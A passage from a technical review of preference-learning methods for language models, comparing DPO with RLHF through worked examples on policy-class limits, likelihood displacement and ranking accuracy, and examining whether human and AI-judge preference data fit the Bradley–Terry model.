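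This method comes closest to making Bradley–Terry unnecessary, but it still assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is an increasing function of the difference between their scores. Kallus's guarantees also assume that the network can represent the best policy.

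## The case that the policy class is the weak point

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can leave a language model worse than it was before training, even if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, comparisons are unlimited, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. This can happen because a real network can't represent every policy.

The policy class is the set of policies that some setting of the network's weights can produce. DPO's derivation assumes a tabular policy, which can change the probability of one response and rescale the rest. In a network, all the probabilities depend on the same weights, so making one response more likely usually changes the relative probabilities of the others. RLHF trains the same kind of network, but it learns the reward separately first, and this difference matters.

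### Projecting the reward onto the network

Each setting of the weights defines a policy, and each policy assigns an implicit reward to every response. If a network has d weights and there are m prompt-response pairs, the implicit rewards it can express form a surface of at most d dimensions in an m-dimensional space. For a language model, m is much larger than d, so the true reward is unlikely to lie on the surface.

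Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO projects the true reward onto this surface. As with other score models, training finds the scores whose preference probabilities are closest in KL divergence to the true ones, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. In DPO, those scores must also be implicit rewards of the network. Unless the true reward is on the surface, the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

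### An example with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B, and 1 for C

At the start, θ is 0, all three responses are equally likely, and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. The network therefore can't make both A and B more likely relative to C, even though both are better.

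The implicit reward of A minus that of C is βθ, and that of B minus that of C is −βθ. The true differences are 1 and 2, so no value of θ fits both. If β is 2 and the data contain only comparisons of A and C, the best fit has 2θ = 1, or θ = 0.5. The policy then gives A 51%, B 19% and C 31%. It favours A, the second-best response, and its average reward has fallen to 1.88.

RLHF would move θ the other way. Let f be 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The slope of the RLHF objective with respect to θ is

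covariance of the reward and f − βθ × variance of f

with both terms computed under the current policy. At θ = 0 the covariance is (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, so the objective improves as θ falls. It is highest at θ = −0.33. The table shows what DPO does with different data, again with β = 2.

| Method and data | θ | A | B | C | Average reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
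| DPO, only A–C pairs | 0.50 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| DPO, ten A–C pairs for every A–B pair and every B–C pair | 0.20 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all pairs | −0.21 | 27% | 41% | 33% | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| DPO, only A–B pairs | −0.25 | 25% | 42% | 33% | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Best tabular policy | – | 31% | 51% | 19% | 2.32 | 2.16 |

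If A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way once A–C pairs outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1.

The row with only A–C pairs is an unfair test of DPO, because no reward model could learn B's reward from those data either, yet Gopalan and colleagues assume that RLHF has already learned the true reward. The row with ten A–C pairs for each of the other pairs is a better test. With unlimited data, even rare comparisons of B reveal its reward, so a flexible reward model or a tabular policy would recover all three rewards exactly. The one-weight policy still ends up below its starting point.

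Poor coverage isn't to blame here. Coverage is poor when the reference policy rarely produces some of the responses that the trained policy could favour. But the starting policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no policy can raise any of these probabilities by more than a factor of three. Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs good coverage to find the best policy, but as Gopalan and colleagues point out, coverage in this sense isn't enough.

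The example assumes that the reward model is more flexible than the policy. A reward model that is too small also projects the true reward onto the rewards it can express, weighting the pairs in the same way as DPO. RLHF's advantage therefore depends on whether the reward model represents rewards better than the policy does. There is some evidence that it does. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Lin and colleagues that DPO's implicit rewards generalise significantly worse than an explicit reward model when the data change. But nobody knows how far the true reward lies from the surface for a network with billions of parameters, and an example whose policy has one parameter is little evidence about that distance.

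### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that RLHF ignores any part of the reward that the network can't act on. For a large β, they show that two rewards lead RLHF to the same weights if their difference δ satisfies

Σ π_ref(y) × δ(y) × gradient of log π_ref(y) = 0

for each weight, where the sum runs over all responses and, with several prompts, averages over them too. In the example, the gradient is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the condition is that δ(A) = δ(B). Adding 5 to the rewards of both A and B makes no difference to RLHF near the starting point, because the network can only trade A against B.

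DPO tries to explain every comparison with θ, including the parts that θ can't explain. AuxDPO gives each response an auxiliary number δ to absorb those parts:

margin = DPO's usual margin + δ(preferred response) − δ(rejected response)

Training adjusts the δs together with the network's weights, subject to the condition above. In the example, θ = −0.25 with δs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 fits all three preferences exactly. For A over C, the margin is 2 × (−0.25) + 2.5 − 1 = 1, as required. The proportions of the pairs no longer affect the result, as long as the data contain at least two of the three kinds. The result differs slightly from RLHF's −0.33 because the method relies on an approximation that becomes exact as β grows. With only A–C pairs, any θ can fit the data perfectly with some choice of δs, so AuxDPO can't help in that case.

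In a language model, AuxDPO adds two numbers, the δs, for each preference pair. Without the condition, the δs could fit all the labels by themselves and the network would learn nothing. But a network usually has far more weights than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses will normally be linearly independent. Then only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large networks, Gopalan and colleagues apply the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and stop the δs from shrinking to zero. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain why the method works in practice.

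AuxDPO does seem to work. In one test, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam. The model scored 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The better of two other DPO variants scored 32.6%. DPO made the model worse in several subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller when the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, where DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

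They also measured accuracy, meaning how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO was more accurate than DPO in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models, two benchmarks, and training data from either the benchmark or UltraFeedback. The table shows the change in accuracy on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback, as a percentage of the untrained model's accuracy.

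| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | −8.2% | +18.4% |

If the policy class is the problem, AuxDPO should help most when few weights can change. Gopalan and colleagues report a clear advantage over DPO when they trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter within it, which fits this prediction. However, they didn't train any of these models with RLHF, so the experiments don't show whether this advantage comes from moving closer to the RLHF policy.

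### Ranking accuracy and the reference policy

The share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability is known as its ranking accuracy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024 with a paper called *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. It seems damning if a model trained on preferences still finds the rejected responses more likely. But the RLHF objective doesn't require anything else. Under the best policy for a reward r,

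log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

For example, suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to produce B as A, and A's reward is higher by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the reward difference multiplies the odds of A over B by e² ≈ 7.4. The best policy still produces B 13.5 times as often as A, because the KL penalty outweighs the mild preference for A.

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's derivation relies on an unstated assumption that this never happens. According to their main theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the best RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability in every pair.

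The "only if" part appears to be wrong. The proof relies on the claim that, starting from the RLHF policy, making A slightly more likely relative to B lowers the DPO loss. This is true if every label favours A. But a reward difference of 0.2 means that judges prefer A only 55% of the time, and the same change raises the loss on the 45% of labels that favour B. With all the labels included, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.2, where B is 13.5 times as likely as A, just as in RLHF. If every label did favour A, the change would lower the loss whether or not the theorem's condition held, so the proof only shows the overfitting that Azar and colleagues described. The paper also acknowledges in an appendix that the central substitution in DPO's derivation is valid with or without that condition.

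The failure it describes can still happen in practice. DPO's loss can fall steadily while the model continues to favour the rejected response. Yang and colleagues add that DPO's gradient weakens as the loss falls. In the example, the weight on the pair drops modestly, from 0.5 at the start to 0.39 when A and B become equally likely. If the reference policy favours B by 46.7 in log-probability, the weight drops to 0.009 by that point.

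Gaps of that size are common. Yang and colleagues report that log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B) has a standard deviation of 46.7 across the pairs in an UltraFeedback-based dataset when the reference model is the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They estimate that the theorem's condition fails for 45.5% of pairs at β = 0.1.

This estimate depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average reward difference divided by β was only 0.20, so the average difference was 0.02. If the rewards were log-odds, judges would have preferred the chosen response only 50.5% of the time, so the reward model's scores were probably on a different scale. With a preference of 80%, the average difference divided by β would be 13.9 instead of 0.20. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, about a third of pairs would still fail the condition.

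Length probably accounts for much of the spread, since 67 extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each lower a response's log-probability by 46.4, however good it is. Comparing the probabilities of whole responses is therefore a poor test of whether a model has learned what people like. Low ranking accuracy mostly reflects the reference policy and the choice of β. It would occur even with a tabular policy, and it is not evidence against Bradley–Terry.

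The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In the resulting loss, the margin first has to make up a handicap of

γ × (1/π_ref(A) + 1/π_ref(B))

where γ sets the strength of the bonus. The formula can't be practical for whole responses as it stands. For a response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, 1/π_ref is about 10³⁰, and the experiments used γ = 0.25. They presumably relied on some rescaled version, such as an average over tokens.

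Yang and colleagues tested CPO with deliberately poor reference policies. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, then trained it on the remaining pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers.

| Share of the data used to spoil the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
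| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

With the original reference policy, CPO reached 34.0% under the same judge, so a bad reference hurts CPO as well. A simpler fix, which treats the reference policy as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response, reached 23.9%. In the main comparison, which used a different judge, CPO narrowly beat DPO, 26.6% to 25.1%. The paper also derives a version with hard constraints but leaves testing it to future work.

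Mohri and Zhong attribute poor ranking accuracy to the network's limited ability to separate similar responses. Their remedy, SA-DPO, requires a larger margin when two responses differ more in meaning. Text generated with SA-DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO can also make the preferred response less likely than it was before training. Razin and colleagues called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), and Pal and colleagues reported it the same year. Both groups studied individual steps of gradient descent, so the optimiser might seem to be at fault.

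Suppose a policy has one weight, w, and the logit of a response is w times the number of exclamation marks it contains. Response A has one, B has two and C has none, and the policy starts at w = 0 with all three equally likely. A judge prefers A to B, and no judge has seen C, which might be a terrible answer. The policy can favour A over B only by lowering w, which also makes A less likely than C. At w = −1, A has fallen from 33% to 24% and B to 9%, while C has risen to 67%.

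Displacement can't happen with a tabular policy that has a separate logit for each response. A small gradient step on one pair raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, which always makes the preferred response more likely. Displacement therefore comes mainly from the policy class.

In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with six Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. They recorded the score of each response before and after a gradient step on its pair. The scores of both preferred and rejected responses sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Base models behaved as expected more often than instruction-tuned ones, but not reliably.

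They also prove that one kind of guarantee survives. Suppose that training has reached a strict minimum of the loss, and someone adds a comparison in which A beats B, with a small weight ε. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two scores, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Retraining then changes the weights by approximately

ε × c × H⁻¹(g_A − g_B)

where c is a positive number. The gap between the two scores changes by

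ε × c × (g_A − g_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (g_A − g_B)

which can't be negative at a strict minimum, because H is positive definite there. So a new vote for A never narrows A's lead over B. But the change in A's own score is proportional to g_Aᵀ H⁻¹ (g_A − g_B), which is negative if the gradients point in similar directions and B's is larger. With the exclamation marks, g_A is 1 and g_B is 2, so A's score falls by one unit and B's by two.

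The guarantee holds for the logistic loss but not for IPO, which can pull a large lead back towards its target. The guarantee also covers only small changes near a minimum, and language model training may stop well before reaching one.

A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a mistake. If both responses in a pair are poor, a good policy should produce both less often. Gopalan and colleagues' example is worse than ordinary displacement because the best of the three responses becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely. This happens at the exact minimum of the loss, so a better optimiser wouldn't help.

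### Many policies with the same loss

DPO has a different problem when the policy class is very flexible. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which has implicit rewards that match the true reward up to a constant.

In the earlier example where judges compare only A and B, the data don't determine C's probability, so a policy that gives C 99.9% can still fit them perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) generalises this result. If the data can include every response and a policy minimises DPO's loss by matching a Bradley–Terry reward, no other policy minimises it. When the data leave some responses out, solutions can give all the compared responses probabilities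 arbitrarily close to zero, even if Bradley–Terry is true.

Hong and colleagues attribute the problem to Bradley–Terry, which doesn't always have a unique maximum likelihood estimate. But Thurstone's Case V and every other model based on score differences share this weakness, because comparisons of A and B contain no information about C. The gap is in the data, since judges see so few of the possible responses that developers have to rely on the network to generalise to the rest. The network can only learn to do this because its policy class is restricted, and that restriction also causes projection errors.

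Their own method replaces Bradley–Terry with an energy-based model, in which a network's output for each response determines that response's probability among all the alternatives. Unlike Bradley–Terry, this model always has a unique maximum likelihood estimate. They fit it with a loss called energy preference alignment (EPA), which can use ordinary preference pairs or more than two responses to a prompt. They report that EPA consistently beats DPO on open benchmarks. That result could have several causes, so it doesn't show that DPO did worse because of multiple minimisers.

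### DPO against PPO

In the first experiments in 2023, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using an example with three possible responses, where the reference policy never produces the third. DPO can minimise its loss with a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, whereas PPO gives them 1, 0 and 0.

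The explanation is again a missing comparison. If the data contain only pairs in which the first response beats the second, the DPO loss approaches its minimum as the second response's probability goes to zero, however the policy divides the remaining probability between the first and third. In RLHF, the KL penalty rules out the third response because the reference policy never produces it, and the penalty is infinite for any policy that does. DPO's derivation includes the same penalty, but its loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so nothing enforces the penalty for other responses.

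The problem in this example is the coverage of the data, not the Bradley–Terry model, and a more expressive network would make it worse. Song and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They constructed an implicit reward that is close to the true one but belongs to a policy far from the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO would arrive at such a reward.

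According to Yang and colleagues, a 2025 comparison by Shi and colleagues found that DPO favours behaviours that are statistically easy to tell apart over those that people value more. Shi and colleagues also gave an example in which DPO never moves a log-linear policy from its starting point. Gopalan and colleagues note that this example needs an unusually symmetric reward, while in their own example the policy gets strictly worse.

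Experiments comparing DPO with PPO can't separate these explanations on their own. Unlike standard DPO, PPO uses a separate reward model, applies the KL penalty directly, and trains on responses the current policy has just generated. Any of these differences could explain a gap in results, though DPO can also be trained on freshly generated responses.

### Training on the model's own responses

Supporters of DPO can reply that most of these failures come from offline data, a fixed set of pairs often written by other models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, which makes it attractive for such data. It also says that no theoretical guarantee covers how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward. In the example with only A–C pairs, the loss falls to its minimum while the average reward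 drops from 2 to 1.88.

On-policy data, sampled from the model being trained, largely fix the problem in that example. If both responses in each pair are sampled independently from the uniform starting policy, all three kinds of comparison are equally common, and θ moves in the right direction, to −0.21. If the pairs are sampled from the current policy throughout training, θ settles at −0.28, and the average reward after the penalty is within 0.002 of RLHF's.

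There is a more general reason for this. When two responses are almost equally popular, the KL divergence that the projection minimises is close to

(true reward difference − implicit reward difference)² / 8

If both responses come independently from the reference policy, the average of this squared error is proportional to the variance, under that policy, of the true reward minus the implicit reward. For a large β, RLHF finds the weights that minimise this variance. So DPO and RLHF take the same first step, however limited the network is, when preferences are mild, β is large, and the pairs come from the reference policy.

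This narrows Gopalan and colleagues' criticism considerably. Their general set-up also draws pairs from the reference policy, but their example works only because one kind of pair dominates the data. A restricted policy class does serious damage when the pairs are unrepresentative, but much less otherwise. Strong preferences still cause some error because the logistic loss gives less weight to mistakes about lopsided pairs, so with equal numbers of pairs θ reaches −0.21 rather than the −0.25 that squared error would give.

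Experiments support the same conclusion, though they don't isolate the cause. According to *BPO* (2025), earlier work found offline DPO less effective than online methods. Researchers looked for the reasons in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), and were still trying to close the gap in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026). Tajwar and colleagues recommended on-policy data in 2024, even when the responses are mediocre. The developers of Apertus and Ministral 3 have since adopted online DPO.

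On-policy data also help with missing comparisons. If training pushes the policy towards a response that judges have never seen, such as C in the exclamation-mark example, the policy will soon produce C in a pair, and a judge can then reject it. This correction can't happen with a fixed dataset. The KL penalty still matters at the start, because a response that the policy never produces can't appear in the data.

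The drawback is that the model has to generate text during training, and someone has to judge it almost immediately. People are too slow and expensive to do this at scale, so developers normally use a reward model or another language model as the judge, which brings back a network that DPO had removed.

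## How well real comparison data fit a score model

Some preferences fit no single set of scores, such as those in the earlier example, where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%. Critics and defenders of Bradley–Terry disagree about how much real preferences resemble these. Psychologists began testing this on people decades before anyone trained a chatbot.

### Tversky's gambles

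In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to get individual people to prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. The experiment used five gambles, the first of which gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Subjects saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to overlook the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance.

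A judge of chatbot answers could do the same by choosing the better-written answer unless the other is clearly more accurate. Given a series of answers, each a little better written and a little less accurate than the one before, this judge would prefer each answer to the one before it but would also prefer the first answer to the last.

Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern he expected. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. Tversky found the violation statistically significant for five of them. In a second experiment, 15 students selected from 36 chose between imaginary college applicants. About 31% of triples violated the condition,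 while Tversky would have expected 20% to violate it by chance if the condition were true.

Since Tversky selected the subjects and designed the options to produce cycles, these figures don't show how common cycles are.

### Preferences that vary without going in circles

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such results don't show that anyone ever had circular preferences. They imagine a professor who ranks three places to meet a student by how close each is to that day's classroom. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but it changes because she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over time, she prefers place A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A.

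They therefore test whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices, which is McFadden's general test. With up to five options, it is enough to check that every three options satisfy

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

The professor's choices just pass, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Six of Tversky's eight subjects broke this rule at least once, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two more sets of gambles. Of the 54 tests, one for each student on each set, two found a significant violation, both by the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. The test could detect violations, since it rejected 76.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives in simulations.

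Other researchers have since found stronger evidence of cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries in which the first is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For example, suppose that one lottery pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, another pays $1, $6 or $8, and a third pays $3, $5 or $7. Each of these comparisons then holds with probability 5/9, so someone who always picks the lottery likelier to pay more will have circular preferences. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern for lotteries of this kind, even after allowing for random variation in transitive preferences. However, it seems to take carefully chosen options to produce them.

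However, a score model is much more restrictive than the mixture of rankings that Regenwetter and colleagues tested. Tversky's first subject chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, the third over the last 60%, and the first over the last only 15%. By their test, this subject's choices are compatible with a mixture of rankings (p = 0.34). But each of the five gambles won between 46% and 54% of its comparisons overall, so Bradley–Terry would give all five nearly the same score and predict about 50% for every pair. The subject's rates ranged from 15% to 85%. The likelihood-ratio statistic is about 51.5, and it would average about 6 if the model were correct.

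This was one person, selected for showing this pattern. But preference datasets pool many people, so they should usually contain mixtures of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues' results support the view that the judges were consistent, but don't particularly support Bradley–Terry.

### Measuring misfit around a triangle

Wills and colleagues measure misfit by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses:

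curl = log-odds of A over B + log-odds of B over C + log-odds of C over A

If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time, the curl is 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.83. The curl is zero for every triangle exactly when the additive log-odds condition holds, which is also exactly when some set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the preferences.

A curl of 1.83 means that if a different judge compares each of the three pairs, the votes are 6.2 times as likely (e^1.83 ≈ 6.2) to form the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A as the reverse cycle. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains that the two cycles are equally likely under Bradley–Terry.

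Wills and colleagues summarize a whole population with one number, the triangle-curl, which is the average squared curl over triples of responses drawn independently from the source of the data. If A, B and C are the only responses and are equally common, two ninths of these triples contain all three. The rest contain a repeated response and have zero curl, so the triangle-curl is 1.83² × 2/9, or about 0.74.

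This number limits how much a score model loses compared with a model that predicts the true probabilities:

(δ²/6) × triangle-curl ≤ extra loss ≤ (1/24) × triangle-curl + approximation error

The approximation error reflects the network's limited ability to represent the best scores. The lower bound requires all true and predicted preferences to lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, δ can be just under 0.2, so the extra loss must be between about 0.005 and 0.031. It is actually 0.026, averaged over random pairs. A third of these pairs compare a response with itself and add no loss.

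A larger network reduces only the approximation error. It still gives each response a single score, so for any three responses A, B and C, the score differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A always add up to zero.

A Bradley–Terry model can order every pair of responses correctly even when the curl is substantial. The best fit to the example predicts 67%, 57% and 73%, which misstates the strength of all three preferences but favors the right response each time. Wills and colleagues prove that the share of judgments a model predicts correctly falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the extra loss. Here that bound is 23 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero.

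Wills and colleagues report no experiments and leave estimating the triangle-curl from data to future work. Distinguishing a curl of 1.83 from zero takes about 18 votes on each of the three pairs, if the estimate must be twice its standard error. If A beat C 85% of the time, closer to the 90.3% that Bradley–Terry predicts, the curl would be 0.50 and the same test would need about 300 votes per pair.

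### What human judgments of responses can show

The most commonly reported statistic about human preference data is how often judges agree. Agreement rates, such as the 72.6% among InstructGPT's labelers, measure how noisy the judgments are, not whether scores fit them. If A beats B and B beats C, each 80% of the time, two judges will agree on 68% of comparisons whether A beats C 80% of the time, which makes an orderly ranking, or C beats A 80% of the time, which makes a cycle.

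Counting cycles in the votes can also mislead, because cycles occur even when Bradley–Terry is exactly true. If a different judge votes on each pair, preferences of 80%, 70% and 90.3% would make about 11% of triangles cyclic. Three equally good responses would raise this to 25%, the most that Bradley–Terry allows. But if one judge with a consistent ranking compares all three pairs, the votes will not form a cycle, even if the population as a whole has circular preferences.

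Regenwetter and colleagues also found cycle counts unreliable for choices between gambles. The two sets of choices that failed their test contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200, but 12 of the sets that passed contained more than 29.

A direct test of Bradley–Terry would need several votes on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. Few preference datasets come close. *OSCAR* (2026) uses 1,689 human votes on six models' answers to 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Six answers make 15 pairs per prompt, so the 1,200 possible pairs average about 1.4 votes each.

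Pooling the prompts gives about 113 votes for each pair of models, enough to detect a fairly large curl. But the pooled votes test whether each model has a single score, not whether each response does. Tang, Wang and Jin reject Bradley–Terry using human votes between chatbots, and their test has the same limitation. If one chatbot is better at code and another at poetry, scores for whole chatbots may fit badly even if scores for the answers to each prompt fit well.

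A larger dataset isn't necessarily a better test of a score model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Each row has two answers and one verdict. At least 95% of the rows come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and in these a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still has a higher score. Preferences derived from a single number can't form a cycle. The same is true of the Apertus pairs, which the developers derived from grades, and of the pairs that Ouyang and colleagues took from one labeler's ranking.

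Datasets made for DPO are even less suitable for testing a score model. Chen and colleagues describe how the developers of Qwen2 generated several responses to a prompt and kept only the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest. This leaves one pair per prompt, so there are no triangles to check. The developers of Llama 3 discarded close pairs, which also removes evidence about weak preferences. Pukdee and colleagues proved that when one source writes the preferred responses and another independently writes the rejected ones, the data fit Bradley–Terry by construction.

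### Cycles among AI judges

An AI judge can compare every pair cheaply, so much of the published evidence on cycles in judgments of model responses concerns AI judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare three models' answers to each of the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, with each pair shown in both orders. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 on the preference datasets UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers.

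| Study | AI judge | Share of cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than chance by this measure. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences for over 96% of instructions. The other judges did better, but all of these models are old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

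*ELSPR* (2025) suggests two explanations for the cycles. Some responses are so similar that the judge can't reliably tell them apart, and others have different strengths, such as rigour and vividness, that no single ranking captures. Xu and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 8.4% of instructions when the three models were about equally good, and on 4.0% when there were clear gaps between them. Position bias also contributed, although some cycles remained when the order of the answers made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the position bias but increased the number of cycles.

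Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found that the cycles disappeared when they averaged win rates over instructions. The averages still deviated slightly from Bradley–Terry. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The curl for these three models is −0.19, about a tenth the size of the curl in the earlier example.

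However, the absence of cycles is only weak evidence for Bradley–Terry. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), if there are no cycles, some reward puts every pair in the order the majority prefers. The preferences of 80%, 70% and 60% also contain no cycle, but they don't fit Bradley–Terry.

Regenwetter and colleagues' idea also applies to language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may switch between several consistent orderings, so that its repeated choices form a cycle when pooled. In that case, a cycle in an AI judge's pooled choices doesn't mean that the judge used an inconsistent ordering on any one occasion.

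The AI results matter because developers now train on AI judgments, but they are a poor guide to human preferences. An AI judge may prefer whichever answer comes first, and one AI judge doesn't represent a population that disagrees about values.

### Predicting new judgments

If cycles are common, models that can represent them should predict new judgments better than Bradley–Terry reward models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests whether such models can learn cycles at all. It builds synthetic datasets by using UltraFeedback's ratings to find three responses to a prompt that form a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Some datasets also include a fourth response that beats all three. Because a score model puts the responses in a single ranking, it can get at most two of the three cyclic pairs right. With the fourth response included,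 its maximum is five pairs out of six, or 83%.

The general preference model and a new model called HRC both learned the best response first, reaching 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle. HRC learned faster and was more accurate in the end. The simplest general preference model, which uses two numbers per response, failed to learn the cycle. It cannot represent both the cycle and a fourth response that beats the other three. If each response's two numbers are drawn as an arrow from the origin, an arrow can beat only those on one side of it. Three arrows that beat one another in a circle must surround the origin, so no fourth arrow can beat all three.

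The researchers deliberately put cycles in these datasets. With real preferences, the gain in accuracy could be very small. Suppose each prompt has three responses, 5% of the triples are cyclic, and every majority in those cycles is 60%. A score model must get one pair in each cycle wrong, which lowers its accuracy on that pair from 60% to 40%. Its accuracy over all pairs would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. Comparing the loss on new judgments would be a more sensitive test, because the loss also depends on how strong the predicted preferences are.

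Jahan and colleagues offer indirect evidence about human judgments. They rated answers on nine qualities, including completeness and coherence, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers' ratings. This is essentially a Bradley–Terry model in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of its nine ratings. They trained it on 70% of a sample of about 5,000 comparisons. It predicted people's choices about as well as leading language models that were given both answers together and so could, in principle, account for cycles.

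That seems encouraging for score models, but the comparison is uneven. The regression was trained on these people's choices, while the language models presumably were not. About 70% of the sample also came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where votes on each comment had already ranked the answers in a single order.

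## Whether the shape of the loss changes the trained model

The Bradley–Terry model determines the curve that DPO's loss applies to the margin. In the best-controlled comparisons, replacing this curve makes little difference to the trained model once researchers have tuned β for each loss. Other changes introduced along with a new loss matter much more.

### Six curves on one task

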